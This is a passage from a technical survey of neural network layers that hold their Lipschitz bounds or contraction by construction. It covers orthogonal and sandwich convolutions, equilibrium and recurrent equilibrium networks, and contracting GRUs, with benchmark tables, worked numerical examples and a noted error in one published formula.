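In the sandwich network with limit 1, the product of the layer norms was 65.9. A gate that multiplied norms would have refused it.

Constraining the layers takes much less computation than a LipSDP gate, which checks every update. A single LipSDP-Neuron check of 1,000 neurons took 28 seconds on a processor. On one graphics card, a sandwich network with 3 million parameters trained for a whole epoch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in 19 seconds, and an orthogonal network of the same size took 20 seconds. The hardware differs, but an epoch contains hundreds of updates, each of which the gate would have to check.

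### Convolutions

A convolution on a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels has 65,536 inputs and as many outputs, so its full matrix would have 4.3 billion entries, too many for any map to orthogonalise directly.

One way around this is to use the Fourier transform. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, as a small matrix that mixes the channels. The sandwich layer and the Cayley layer apply their formulas at every frequency. In the example, this requires 32 × 17 = 544 inversions of 64 × 64 matrices per layer, since the other frequencies follow by symmetry. The resulting kernel usually covers the whole image, so the trained network still needs Fourier transforms or very large kernels.

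Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) computes the exponential series instead, by applying one small convolution repeatedly. It keeps 5 terms of the series in training and 12 at inference. Because SOC scales the kernel to norm 1, the omitted terms add up to at most about 0.01 in training and $2\times10^{-9}$ at inference.

Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, work on the kernel entries themselves. In one dimension, a convolution computes $y[i]=\sum_tK[t]\,u[i-t]$. They rewrite it as a system whose state stores the last few inputs:

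$$x[i+1]=\mathbf Ax[i]+\mathbf Bu[i],\qquad y[i]=\mathbf Cx[i]+\mathbf Du[i].$$

The matrices $\mathbf A$ and $\mathbf B$ are fixed and only shift past inputs through the memory, while $\mathbf C$ and $\mathbf D$ contain all the kernel entries. The Lipschitz condition on a convolution therefore becomes an LMI whose size depends on the kernel and not on the image, and a Cayley transform again generates weights that satisfy it. Images require a version with one memory per direction.

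After training, the layer is an ordinary convolution with a small kernel. Pauli, Wang and colleagues report that it runs orders of magnitude faster than layers built in the Fourier domain. It also accepts zero padding, strides and pooling, which the Fourier layers handle badly or not at all. For fully connected layers, the formula is the same as the sandwich layer's.

### Residual blocks with several inner layers

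CPL and SLL allow only one activation layer between the input and the addition. Ordinary residual networks have two or more. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, consider blocks of the form

$$x^+=Ax+Bw_n,\qquad w_i=\phi(C_iw_{i-1}+b_i),\qquad w_0=x.$$

The skip connection $A$ adds a block in the corner of the LipSDP matrix, so the sandwich derivation no longer applies. A different construction factorises the matrix as $\mathbf L\mathbf D\mathbf L^\top$, with $\mathbf L$ lower triangular and $\mathbf D$ block diagonal, and chooses the weights one after another so that every diagonal block stays positive. The first diagonal block, for example, requires $\|A\|\le L$. To limit a norm, the construction uses $\gamma W(\alpha I+W^\top W)^{-1/2}$, which has norm below $\gamma$ for any free matrix $W$.

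The idea is sound, but the formula in the December 2025 version contains an error. The last diagonal block should include the interaction between the skip connection and the final inner layer, and the published expression omits it. A block with two inner layers, one ReLU in each and a limit of 1 is enough to show the effect. With $\alpha=1$ throughout, set the free parameters for $A$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ to 1 and the one for $B$ to 3. The published formulas then give

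$$f(x)=0.707\,x+0.548\,\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(0.707\,x)),$$

whose slope for positive $x$ is 1.09. The correct last block is about −1.0, whereas the published expression gives +0.1.

Juston and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 tabular data sets. If their code follows the published formula, part of the gain could come from exceeding the Lipschitz bound. An error in the theorem behind a construction affects every network built with that construction. Running an independent certifier on a few random parameter settings would have revealed this error.

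The method also fixes every multiplier at 1. This excludes no functions with ReLU, because rescaling a neuron has the same effect as changing its multiplier, but it can exclude some with tanh.

### Time and memory

Prach and colleagues made the fairest comparison of these layers for image classifiers. They trained seven kinds in the same architecture, with the same loss and optimiser, and gave each a fixed amount of training time on one A100 graphics card instead of a fixed number of epochs. Model sizes ranged from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters.

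The table shows certified accuracy after 24 hours for the best of four model sizes. The perturbation size is a Euclidean length of 36/255, or 0.14, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of this size spread evenly over a CIFAR image changes each value by less than one of the 256 brightness levels.

| Layer | Extra work in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | five convolutions instead of one | 66.3% | 34.9% |
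| CPL | second convolution, norm estimate | 65.2% | 33.2% |
| LOT | Newton iterations at every frequency | 64.6% | 32.5% |
| SLL | second convolution, column scaling | 62.8% | 30.5% |
| AOL | column scaling | 61.5% | 31.4% |
| BCOP | repeated orthogonalisation | 61.5% | 31.2% |
| Cayley | matrix inverse at every frequency | 61.1% | 30.5% |

CPL trained only slightly slower than a standard convolution, and SOC took about three times as long. Cayley, LOT and BCOP (an orthogonal convolution explained below) took much longer because they have to transform their weights, which requires computation that grows with $c^3$, where $c$ is the number of channels. For Cayley and LOT, this is also multiplied by the number of pixels. The computation for CPL and SOC grows with $c^2$, as in a standard convolution. The largest LOT model didn't fit in 80 GB of memory.

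The ranking changes at inference, because a program can transform the weights once and store the result. AOL and BCOP then run as fast as a standard convolution, but SOC still has to apply its convolution many times. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC when computation is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when inference speed matters most.

The time limit affects these results. The medium-sized models usually beat the largest ones, which got through fewer epochs.

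### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later work reached higher accuracy with larger models and longer training. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, whose layers use block reflectors. These are orthogonal matrices of the form $I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ and can be computed without iterative approximation.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrix directly instead of through free parameters. Each step multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix $\Delta$, which keeps it orthogonal. Because the steps are small, *LipNeXt* usually approximates the exponential by $I+\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^2$. This takes two or three matrix multiplications, but it always stretches slightly, because the squared singular values of the factor are $1+\theta^4/4$,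 where $\theta$ is an angle of rotation. For the largest steps that use this approximation, a singular value grows by about 2 parts in 10 million. At the end of every epoch, *LipNeXt* resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one, so only those checkpoints are orthogonal up to rounding.

All results below are for perturbations of 36/255 and training without extra generated images. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet 1,000.

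| Data set | Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich | 26M | 46.3% | 35.3% |
| | BRONet | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Sandwich | 39M | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| | BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% |
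| | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| | LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0% | 41.2% |

At equal size, LipNeXt leads BRONet on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 percentage points, so much of the improvement comes from scale. Extra data can help as much as scale does, since BRONet trained with additional generated images reached 40.7% on ImageNet, slightly more than the LipNeXt model with 1 billion parameters and no extra images.

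The main advance is that such large models have become practical to train. On eight H100 graphics cards, the LipNeXt model with 1 billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, while BRONet with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, so it cannot use the cards' fast low-precision arithmetic.

The ranking of the models also depends on the perturbation size. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, a 2022 AOL network certifies 49.0% of test images and the better LipNeXt model 45.9%, although the AOL network classifies only 71.6% of unperturbed images correctly. At a perturbation size of 1 on ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier 51-million-parameter model.

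### Shrinking signals and difficult starts

When the architecture enforces the bound, no update has to be rejected, but good weights can still be hard to reach, partly because signals shrink with depth. A large square matrix with random independent entries stretches a vector at most about twice as much as it stretches a typical one. Spectral normalisation scales that maximum stretch to 1, so a typical signal halves at every layer, and about a millionth of it is left after 20 layers. Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation.

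*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network Weight Parameterization Initialization* (2026) cites an analysis of feedforward networks with Lipschitz-bounded layers, which found that the variance of the signal falls faster than linearly with depth. AOL, CPL and SLL layers can all shrink signals, but Prach and colleagues looked for vanishing gradients when training with them and found no sign of any. The two findings are compatible because the analysis concerns the initial weights, which training can change. Hu and colleagues note that AOL, CPL and SLL layers end up nearly orthogonal even when they don't start that way.

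Initialization still affects how well these layers perform. In the comparison by Prach and colleagues, layers with a built-in skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did best, followed by AOL and LOT, which start as the identity, and then BCOP and Cayley, which have neither feature. Prach and colleagues suggest that MaxMin reduces the signal's variation when it alternates with layers far from the identity. CPL was sensitive to its initial weights, and the small CPL model ran into numerical errors on CIFAR-100.

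Adding layers also brought diminishing returns in LipNeXt, even though its matrices preserve length. On 400 ImageNet classes with a perturbation size of 1, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going to 128 raised it only to 26.8%.

The maps themselves can shrink the gradient, as $\tanh$ did in the two-weight example. In two dimensions, the Cayley transform of $A=\begin{bmatrix}0&-q\\q&0\end{bmatrix}$ is a rotation by $2\arctan q$. A rotation by 90° needs $q=1$, but one by 179° needs $q=115$, where a small change in $q$ changes the angle about 6,600 times less than it does at $q=1$. No finite $q$ gives a rotation by 180°. The matrix exponential of $A$ reaches 180° at $q=\pi$, and its angle changes at a constant rate with $q$.

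These problems don't make every construction slow to train. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang and Manchester's sandwich networks got below an unconstrained network's final test error in fewer than half as many epochs. The sandwich networks had loose Lipschitz bounds of 100 and 10, so this result is weak evidence about training under a bound of 1.

### Disconnected orthogonal convolutions

Orthogonal matrices form two sets, one with determinant 1 and the other with −1, and no continuous path connects them. The exponential and the Cayley transform reach only the first set. A network can often compensate, because swapping two hidden neurons flips the sign of the determinant in the layers on both sides.

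The set of orthogonal convolutions splits into many more disconnected pieces. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the kernel is small compared with the image, a single-channel convolution preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may change its sign. A 3 × 3 kernel therefore has 18 possibilities, and small training steps can't move between them.

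With several channels, the pieces contain more than single points, but they remain separate. Li, Haque and colleagues drew attention to this in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019). The one-dimensional case shows why. For a kernel with $k$ matrices $K_0,\dots,K_{k-1}$ acting on $n$ channels, define $K(z)=\sum_tK_tz^t$. If the convolution is orthogonal, then

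$$\det K(z)=\pm z^m$$

for some whole number $m$ between 0 and $n(k-1)$. This number is the total shift, added up over all channels. A gradual change to the kernel cannot change a whole number, so there are at least $2(n(k-1)+1)$ pieces. With 64 channels and kernels of length 3, that makes 258. A network that starts with the wrong total shift keeps it throughout training.

The same paper introduced BCOP, which builds a $k\times k$ kernel from $2k-1$ orthogonalised matrices, and proposed doubling the number of channels as a remedy. In the one-dimensional case, if the $n$ channels of interest need a total shift of $m$, the $n$ extra channels can take a total shift of $n(k-1)-m$ and, if necessary, a change of sign. The total shift across all the channels is always $n(k-1)$, so a single connected piece of the larger set contains every orthogonal convolution on $n$ channels. Doubling the channels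 gives the kernel four times as many entries.

LipNeXt avoids the problem by fixing the shifts in advance. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts fixed groups of channels by one pixel, with one group per direction, and then multiplies by the matrix's transpose. Training changes only the matrices, which can vary continuously. The designer chooses how many channels to shift, and Hu and colleagues got the best results when they shifted an eighth or a sixteenth of them in each direction.

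## Recurrent and implicit models that contract for every parameter value

A recurrent network $x^+=\phi(Wx+Bu+b)$ applies the same $W$ at every step, so an engineer who wants it to contract has to control what $W$ does to the state. The diagonal test does this by requiring $W^\top PW\preceq\rho^2P$ for some positive diagonal $P$ and some $\rho<1$. To turn the test into a construction, write $P=D^2$ with $D$ positive and diagonal, and compute

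$$W=\rho\,D^{-1}ND,\qquad \|N\|\le1.$$

This gives exactly the matrices that pass the test. Solving for $N$ gives $N=DWD^{-1}/\rho$, so $\|N\|\le1$ means $D^{-1}W^\top D^2WD^{-1}\preceq\rho^2I$. Multiplying on the left and right by $D$ gives the test, and each step is reversible.

Both factors are easy to generate from free parameters. A free vector $d$ gives $D=\mathrm{diag}(e^d)$, and a free matrix $V$ gives $N=V(I+V^\top V)^{-1/2}$, which can be any matrix with norm below 1. The input weights $B$ and the biases need no constraint, because they cancel when comparing two copies of the model that receive the same input.

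The earlier matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and 2 in the corner comes from

$$\rho=0.61,\qquad D=\mathrm{diag}(1,10),\qquad N=\begin{bmatrix}0.82&0.33\\0&0.82\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each weight is $W_{ij}=\rho N_{ij}D_j/D_i$. The diagonal weights cannot exceed $\rho$ in size, but the off-diagonal weights can grow with the ratio $D_j/D_i$, which has no fixed limit during training. The largest such ratio is also the constant factor in the contraction bound when the bound is stated in ordinary distance. Setting $D_i=K^{\tanh(d_i)/2}$ instead keeps that constant below a chosen $K$.

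The construction cannot produce the contracting networks that the test wrongly rejects. For example, no choice of parameters with $\rho<1$ produces the matrix with rows $(0.6,\,0.6)$ and $(-0.6,\,-0.6)$, although a network with those weights contracts. Producing this matrix requires a construction based on the wider test, and the published construction of that kind uses an implicit layer.

### Implicit layers and the need for one solution

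An implicit layer outputs a solution $z$ of $z=\sigma(Wz+Ux+b)$. Even a single ReLU neuron, $z=\mathrm{relu}(wz+u)$, can go wrong:

| $w$ | $u$ | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 2 | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| −5 | 6 | 1 |

If the equation has no solution, the layer has no output, and if it has more than one, the output depends on where the solver starts. Training also requires a unique solution, because computing the gradient involves differentiating the equation at its solution and inverting $I-JW$, where $J$ is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. In *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) saw unconstrained implicit models become unstable during training in a number of cases.

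The single neuron has exactly one solution for every $u$ when $w<1$. Requiring the right-hand side to be a contraction would demand $|w|<1$ and so exclude $w=-5$ for no good reason. Monotone-operator networks, which Winston and Kolter introduced in 2020, use a condition that admits it:

$$2I-W-W^\top\succ0.$$

To see why this rules out a second solution, suppose two solutions for the same input differ by $\Delta z$. Their pre-activations then differ by $W\Delta z$, and the slope inequality behind LipSDP gives $\Delta z^\top(W\Delta z-\Delta z)\ge0$. The condition makes the same expression negative unless $\Delta z=0$.

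The construction sets $W=I-V^\top V-\varepsilon I-S$, with $V$ free, $\varepsilon$ a small positive constant and $S$ skew-symmetric. Since $S$ cancels in $W+W^\top$, the condition's left-hand side becomes $2V^\top V+2\varepsilon I$, which is always positive definite.

Plain iteration can fail to converge even when the solution is unique. For $w=-5$ and $u=6$, starting from 0, it alternates between 0 and 6 forever. Moving $z$ only a tenth of the way toward $wz+u$ before applying the ReLU gives $z\leftarrow\mathrm{relu}(0.4z+0.6)$, which produces 0, 0.6, 0.84, 0.94 and converges to 1. This is the simplest of the operator-splitting methods that these networks use. Revay and colleagues prefer a faster one, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which requires a new matrix inverse each time the weights change.

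Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks widen the condition by giving each neuron a positive multiplier, collected in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$:

$$2\Lambda-\Lambda W-W^\top\Lambda\succ0.$$

A feedforward network in which one neuron feeds another with weight 3 has one solution, since the neurons can be computed in order. Its $W$ has a 3 in the upper right corner and zeros elsewhere. The monotone condition excludes any such weight of size 2 or more, but the network satisfies the wider condition with multipliers $(1,3)$.

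Revay and colleagues use contraction to prove that an implicit layer has a solution, even though the layer has no time steps of its own. They consider the system $\dot v=-v+W\sigma(v)+Ux+b$, which contracts in some weighted norm under the wider condition. The system therefore settles at a single point, which gives the layer's output.

A bound $\gamma$ on the Lipschitz constant from $x$ to the output $y=W_oz+b_y$ adds two terms to the construction. With $\Psi=\Lambda^{-1}=\mathrm{diag}(e^d)$, it becomes

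$$W=I-\Psi\left(\tfrac1{2\gamma}W_o^\top W_o+\tfrac1{2\gamma}\Lambda UU^\top\Lambda+V^\top V+\varepsilon I+S\right).$$

For one active ReLU neuron with $\Psi=1$, the slope from $x$ to $y$ is $W_oU/(1-W)$. The formula makes $1-W$ larger than $(W_o^2+U^2)/(2\gamma)$, and $2|W_oU|\le W_o^2+U^2$, so the slope's magnitude stays below $\gamma$. The input weight $U$ and output weight $W_o$ can take any value, and the formula adjusts $W$ to match.

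Revay and colleagues compared these networks on MNIST digits with other implicit models and with a fully connected network trained by the Lipschitz-margin method. They searched for the steepest slope and attacked each network with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 5.

| Network | Guaranteed bound | Steepest slope found | Test error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, unconstrained | none | 239 | 2.08% | 48.8% |
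| Monotone-operator | not set | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | not set | 17.5 | 2.3% | 59.4% |
| Lipschitz-bounded | 5 | 2.91 | 1.81% | 46.4% |
| Lipschitz-bounded | 1 | 0.87 | 2.36% | 19.4% |
| Lipschitz-bounded | 0.2 | 0.18 | 7.41% | 14.4% |

A limit of 1 cut the error under attack by more than half and raised the error on clean images by 0.3 percentage points. The attack was a fast gradient method, so a stronger one could raise every figure in the last column. The increase in clean error was larger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where a convolutional version with a limit of 2 had a clean error of 22.75%, compared with 19.5% for the monotone-operator network.

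The constraint added almost no training time. An epoch took 14.8 seconds with a Lipschitz limit of 5 and 16.1 seconds for the unconstrained implicit network, whereas ADMM had slowed training by a factor of roughly 50 to 100. Revay and colleagues judge that barriers and projections become a major bottleneck even for networks with 100 neurons or fewer.

### The recurrent equilibrium network

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, put an implicit layer inside a recurrent model. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has a state $x$ with $n$ entries and $q$ neurons with outputs $w$:

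$$\begin{aligned}
x^+&=Ax+B_1w+B_2u+b_x,\\
w&=\sigma(v),\qquad v=C_1x+D_{11}w+D_{12}u+b_v,\\
y&=C_2x+D_{21}w+D_{22}u+b_y.
\end{aligned}$$

The neurons feed each other through $D_{11}$, so $w$ solves an implicit equation at every time step. With $B_1=0$, the state follows a linear system. With $A=0$, $B_1=I$ and $D_{11}=0$, the model is the ordinary recurrent network from the start of this section.

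A REN contracts if some positive definite $P$ and positive diagonal $\Lambda$ satisfy

$$\begin{bmatrix}P&-C_1^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda C_1&2\Lambda-\Lambda D_{11}-D_{11}^\top\Lambda\end{bmatrix}-\begin{bmatrix}A^\top\\B_1^\top\end{bmatrix}P\begin{bmatrix}A&B_1\end{bmatrix}\succ0.$$

For two copies with the same input, multiplying by the differences $(\Delta x,\Delta w)$ on both sides gives

$$\Delta x^\top P\Delta x-(\Delta x^+)^\top P\Delta x^+\;>\;2\,\Delta w^\top\Lambda(\Delta v-\Delta w)\;\ge\;0.$$

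The last step uses the slope inequality again, so the weighted distance falls at every time step. The lower right block of the matrix inequality is the uniqueness condition for the implicit layer, so this one inequality guarantees both contraction and uniqueness. For the ordinary recurrent network, the matrix inequality reduces to the wider contraction test, so a REN can represent the matrix that the diagonal construction excluded.

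The inequality contains products of unknowns, such as $\Lambda C_1$ and $A^\top PA$. Revay and colleagues remove them by writing the model as

$$Ex^+=Fx+Gw+\dots,\qquad \Lambda v=Kx+Mw+\dots,$$

where the dots stand for inputs and biases. With one more positive definite matrix $Q$, contraction follows from

$$\begin{bmatrix}E+E^\top-Q&-K^\top&F^\top\\-K&2\Lambda-M-M^\top&G^\top\\F&G&Q\end{bmatrix}\succ0.$$

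This is an LMI, and it implies the first inequality with $P=E^\top Q^{-1}E$. Training could enforce it with a barrier, but there is a simpler way. Any positive definite matrix of the right size can serve as the left-hand side, so the construction starts from such a matrix and reads the weights off it:

1. Take a free square matrix $X$ of size $2n+q$ and compute $H=X^\top X+\varepsilon I$, which is positive definite for every $X$.
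2. Cut $H$ into three rows and columns of blocks, of sizes $n$, $q$ and $n$. (The paper lists the sizes as $n$, $n$ and $q$, which doesn't fit the inequality.) Set $F=H_{31}$, $G=H_{32}$, $K=-H_{21}$ and $Q=H_{33}$.
3. Take a free matrix $Y$ and set $E=\tfrac12(H_{11}+Q+Y-Y^\top)$, so that $E+E^\top-Q=H_{11}$.
4. Split $H_{22}$ into $T-L-L^\top$, with $T$ diagonal and $L$ strictly lower triangular. Set $\Lambda=T/2$ and $M=L$.
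5. Recover $A=E^{-1}F$, $B_1=E^{-1}G$, $C_1=\Lambda^{-1}K$ and $D_{11}=\Lambda^{-1}M$. All other weights and biases are free.

Step 4 gives an acyclic REN, in which each neuron depends only on earlier ones, so the program can compute them in order without a solver. For a full $D_{11}$, step 4 instead takes a free vector $g$ and a free matrix $Y_2$, and sets $\Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(e^g)$ and $M=\Lambda-\tfrac12(H_{22}+Y_2-Y_2^\top)$.

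With one state and one neuron, and ignoring $\varepsilon$, the steps are short enough to follow by hand. Let

$$X=\begin{bmatrix}2&-1&1\\0&1&2\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{bmatrix}4&-2&2\\-2&2&1\\2&1&6\end{bmatrix},\qquad Y=0.$$

Then $F=2$, $G=1$, $K=2$, $Q=6$, $E=5$ and $\Lambda=1$, and the model is $x^+=0.4x+0.2\,\sigma(2x+\dots)$. Its slope lies between 0.4 and 0.8. If a large update changes the 2 in the second row of $X$ to 20, the slope lies between 0.01 and 0.20, so the new model is very different but still contracts.

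The map produces every REN that satisfies the contraction inequality. Given such a REN with its $P$ and $\Lambda$, we can find $X$ by setting $E=Q=P$, multiplying everything by a constant large enough to absorb $\varepsilon I$, and factoring the result. Manchester and colleagues describe the same construction without the neurons for linear models, where the map produces every stable system.

They also explain that the implicit layer removes the need for a barrier. In the earlier robust recurrent network, which has $D_{11}=0$, the middle block of the LMI must be the diagonal matrix $2\Lambda$, but the middle block of $X^\top X$ usually isn't diagonal. The implicit layer lets neurons take each other's outputs as inputs, so the block no longer has to be diagonal.

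Replacing $Q$ by $Q/\alpha$ in step 3 sets the speed of contraction. Because $\alpha$ limits the squared distance, making the distance itself shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step requires $\alpha=0.81$. Adding terms to $H$ that grow with the input and output weights limits the Lipschitz constant from input sequence to output sequence to $\gamma$, much as in the implicit layer.

### System identification with RENs

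Revay and colleagues tested RENs on system identification, where a model learns to reproduce the measured response of a physical system. Their main data set contains readings from three accelerometers on an F-16 fighter jet while a shaker on the wing vibrates the aircraft. They used four of its seven experiments for training and three for testing, each with 73,728 samples. They compared a REN with 75 states and 150 neurons to an LSTM and a standard recurrent network. Each model had about 118,000 parameters.

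The table gives results for the acyclic REN. Error is the root mean square prediction error, relative to the size of the true signal. Sensitivity is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a search found.

| Limit on sensitivity | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity found | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| Test error | 30.0% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.2% | 16.2% |

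With no set limit, the REN had a slightly lower test error than the LSTM and about a tenth of the standard recurrent network's sensitivity. A limit as tight as 10 nearly doubled the REN's error. For limits up to 40, the search found sensitivities of at least 87% of the limit, so the limit was constraining the model and the certificate was fairly tight. At 100 it found only 61%, which could mean either that the certificate was looser or that the model didn't need that much sensitivity.

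The earlier robust recurrent network, which also contracts, had a 24% error with no set limit, compared with 16% for the REN. Full RENs had errors from 16.8% to 30.3%, no better than acyclic ones. On a second benchmark, an electronic circuit with heavy process noise, the REN was about 1% as sensitive as the standard network.

The construction also simplified training. The earlier network needed a barrier and a line search, and Revay and colleagues note that satisfying LMIs at every iteration limits such methods to relatively small networks. The REN trained with ordinary Adam for 70 epochs, and its loss fell in about as many steps as the LSTM's. Its matrix $X$ is 300 × 300, so computing $X^\top X$ takes 27 million multiplications. Running the model once through a training sequence of 1,024 samples takes about twice as many, and the program computes $X^\top X$ only once per update.

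Contraction guarantees that all trajectories converge to one another, but training still has to make them converge to the correct one. Revay and colleagues show this with an observer, a model that estimates a system's hidden state from measurements. They simulated a reaction-diffusion process at 51 points and gave a REN one measurement from the centre. The REN's estimate started from a wrong state and quickly converged to the true one, whereas a second copy of the simulation started from the same wrong state did not.

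If the observer's one-step prediction is never off by more than $e$, its eventual error is at most $2ec/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the contraction factor per step and $c$ is the constant for converting weighted distance into ordinary distance. With $e=0.01$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $c=10$, the bound is 2.

### Faster and smaller versions

A full REN runs a solver at every time step. An acyclic one avoids the solver but computes its neurons one after another, which makes poor use of a graphics card. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, replace the implicit layer with an ordinary feedforward network $\phi$ that is 1-Lipschitz by construction. The state follows $x^+=Ax+B_1\phi(C_1x+\dots)+\dots$, and it contracts if

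$$\begin{bmatrix}P-C_1^\top C_1&0\\0&I\end{bmatrix}-\begin{bmatrix}A^\top\\B_1^\top\end{bmatrix}P\begin{bmatrix}A&B_1\end{bmatrix}\succ0.$$

This inequality uses only the fact that $\phi$ cannot increase distances. Its size depends on how many signals enter and leave $\phi$, so adding layers inside $\phi$ does not make the inequality larger. Barbara and colleagues report training and inference up to about ten times faster than with RENs, at similar test error.

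A trained model may also have more states than it needs. Simply deleting some can destroy contraction. The linear system with

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1.2&1\\-1&-0.8\end{bmatrix}$$

is stable, with both eigenvalues equal to 0.2, but deleting its second state leaves $x^+=1.2x$, which is unstable. The certificate shows how to remove states safely. Choose the directions to keep, as the columns of a matrix $V$ scaled so that $V^\top PV=I$, and use $V^\top PAV$ as the new state matrix. Since $P$ defines the distance that shrinks, and this projection cannot increase that distance, the smaller model still contracts. With the $P$ that solves $P-A^\top PA=I$, keeping the first state gives $x^+=0.59x$. The same projection works for a REN if $B_1$ becomes $V^\top PB_1$ and $C_1$ becomes $C_1V$. It preserves contraction, but the smaller model may fit the data less well.

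### A construction with a step-size condition

The models so far satisfy a condition on the discrete update that the computer actually runs. Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, start from continuous time instead. They design a contracting version of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent network that learns how much of its state to overwrite at each step. Its state follows $\dot z=\kappa\,g(z,o)$, where $o$ is the observation and the gain $\kappa$ sets the speed. Spectral normalisation and suitable fixed settings ensure that the Jacobian $J$ of $g$ with respect to $z$ satisfies

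$$J+J^\top\preceq-2I,$$

which makes the state contract at rate $\kappa$.

Andrieu and colleagues used the contracting GRU to correct the drift in a mobile robot's estimate of its own position, using 27 km of driving recorded in four buildings. Over five training runs, it was more accurate than an ordinary GRU and varied much less from run to run. The ordinary GRU also seemed to have learned to contract. In 20 trials, two copies of it that started from different states and received the same inputs quickly converged. Those trials cover only the inputs and starting states tested, whereas the construction guarantees contraction for every input in its stated range.

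A program can't run the continuous system exactly. It takes steps of length $\delta$, with $z_{k+1}=z_k+\delta\kappa\,g(z_k,o_k)$. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L_z$ in the state, one step multiplies the squared distance between two copies by at most

$$1-2\delta\kappa+\delta^2\kappa^2L_z^2.$$

The continuous condition supplies the helpful middle term but does not bound the last one. Andrieu and colleagues therefore require $\delta\kappa L_z^2\le1$, which ensures that each step multiplies the distance by at most $1-\delta\kappa/2$.

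A two-dimensional example shows that this isn't just caution in the proof. Let $g(z,o)=Jz+o$ with

$$J=\begin{bmatrix}-1&-3\\3&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

It has $L_z^2=10$ and satisfies the continuous condition exactly, since $J+J^\top=-2I$. With $\delta\kappa=0.1$, each step multiplies distances by 0.95. With the same weights but $\delta\kappa=0.3$, each step multiplies them by 1.14, so two copies end up 3.7 times as far apart after ten steps, even though the continuous system contracts.

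The guarantee for the running network therefore holds for every parameter value only if the step size is small enough for every parameter value. Training can change $L_z$, so a designer has to limit $L_z$ by construction too, or bound it after training and check that $\delta$ is small enough. Doubling $\kappa$ to forget the initial state faster halves the largest permitted step. If the deployed system samples its sensors less often than in the training data and uses the longer interval as $\delta$, the guarantee can fail even if the weights stay the same.

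Applying a contraction test to the discrete update avoids this condition. For example, suppose the update is $z^+=(1-h)z+h\,\phi(Wz+Uo+b)$ with $W=\rho D^{-1}ND$. In the norm weighted by $D^2$, the first term contributes at most $1-h$ to the contraction factor and the second at most $h\rho$. The factor is therefore at most $1-h(1-\rho)$, which is below 1 for every step size $0<h\le 1$.

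## Which functions and how much accuracy the constraint removes

Even with perfect training, a constrained network may fit its data worse than an unconstrained one. The constraint excludes some functions, and the certificate cannot verify some of the functions that do satisfy the constraint. A parameterisation may also be unable to represent some weights that satisfy the certificate.

All three losses can occur in the two-weight network $a\tanh(bx)$. In this example, the constraint is $|ab|\le1$ and the loss function is the earlier $(a-3)^2+(b-0.5)^2$. The certifier checks each layer separately, and training uses spectral normalisation, which turns each layer's single weight into 1 or −1.

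| Permitted weights | Best point | Loss | Cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | (3, 0.5) | 0 | |
| $\lvert ab\rvert\le1$ | (2.98, 0.34) | 0.027 | constraint |
| $\lvert a\rvert\le1$ and $\lvert b\rvert\le1$ | (1, 0.5) | 4.00 | certificate |
| $a=\pm1$ and $b=\pm1$ | (1, 1) | 4.25 | parameterisation |

A gate with this certifier can't get below 4.00 either, because the constraint and the certificate restrict it too. Only the last 0.25 is specific to the construction, and a better map such as $a=\tanh u$, $b=\tanh v$ removes it. A complete parameterisation of a certificate can therefore represent every function that a gate with the same certificate would accept. The sandwich layer is complete in this sense for LipSDP. But a gate that tests $|ab|$ directly can reach 0.027, so a construction based on a weaker certificate can still do worse than a gate with a stronger one.

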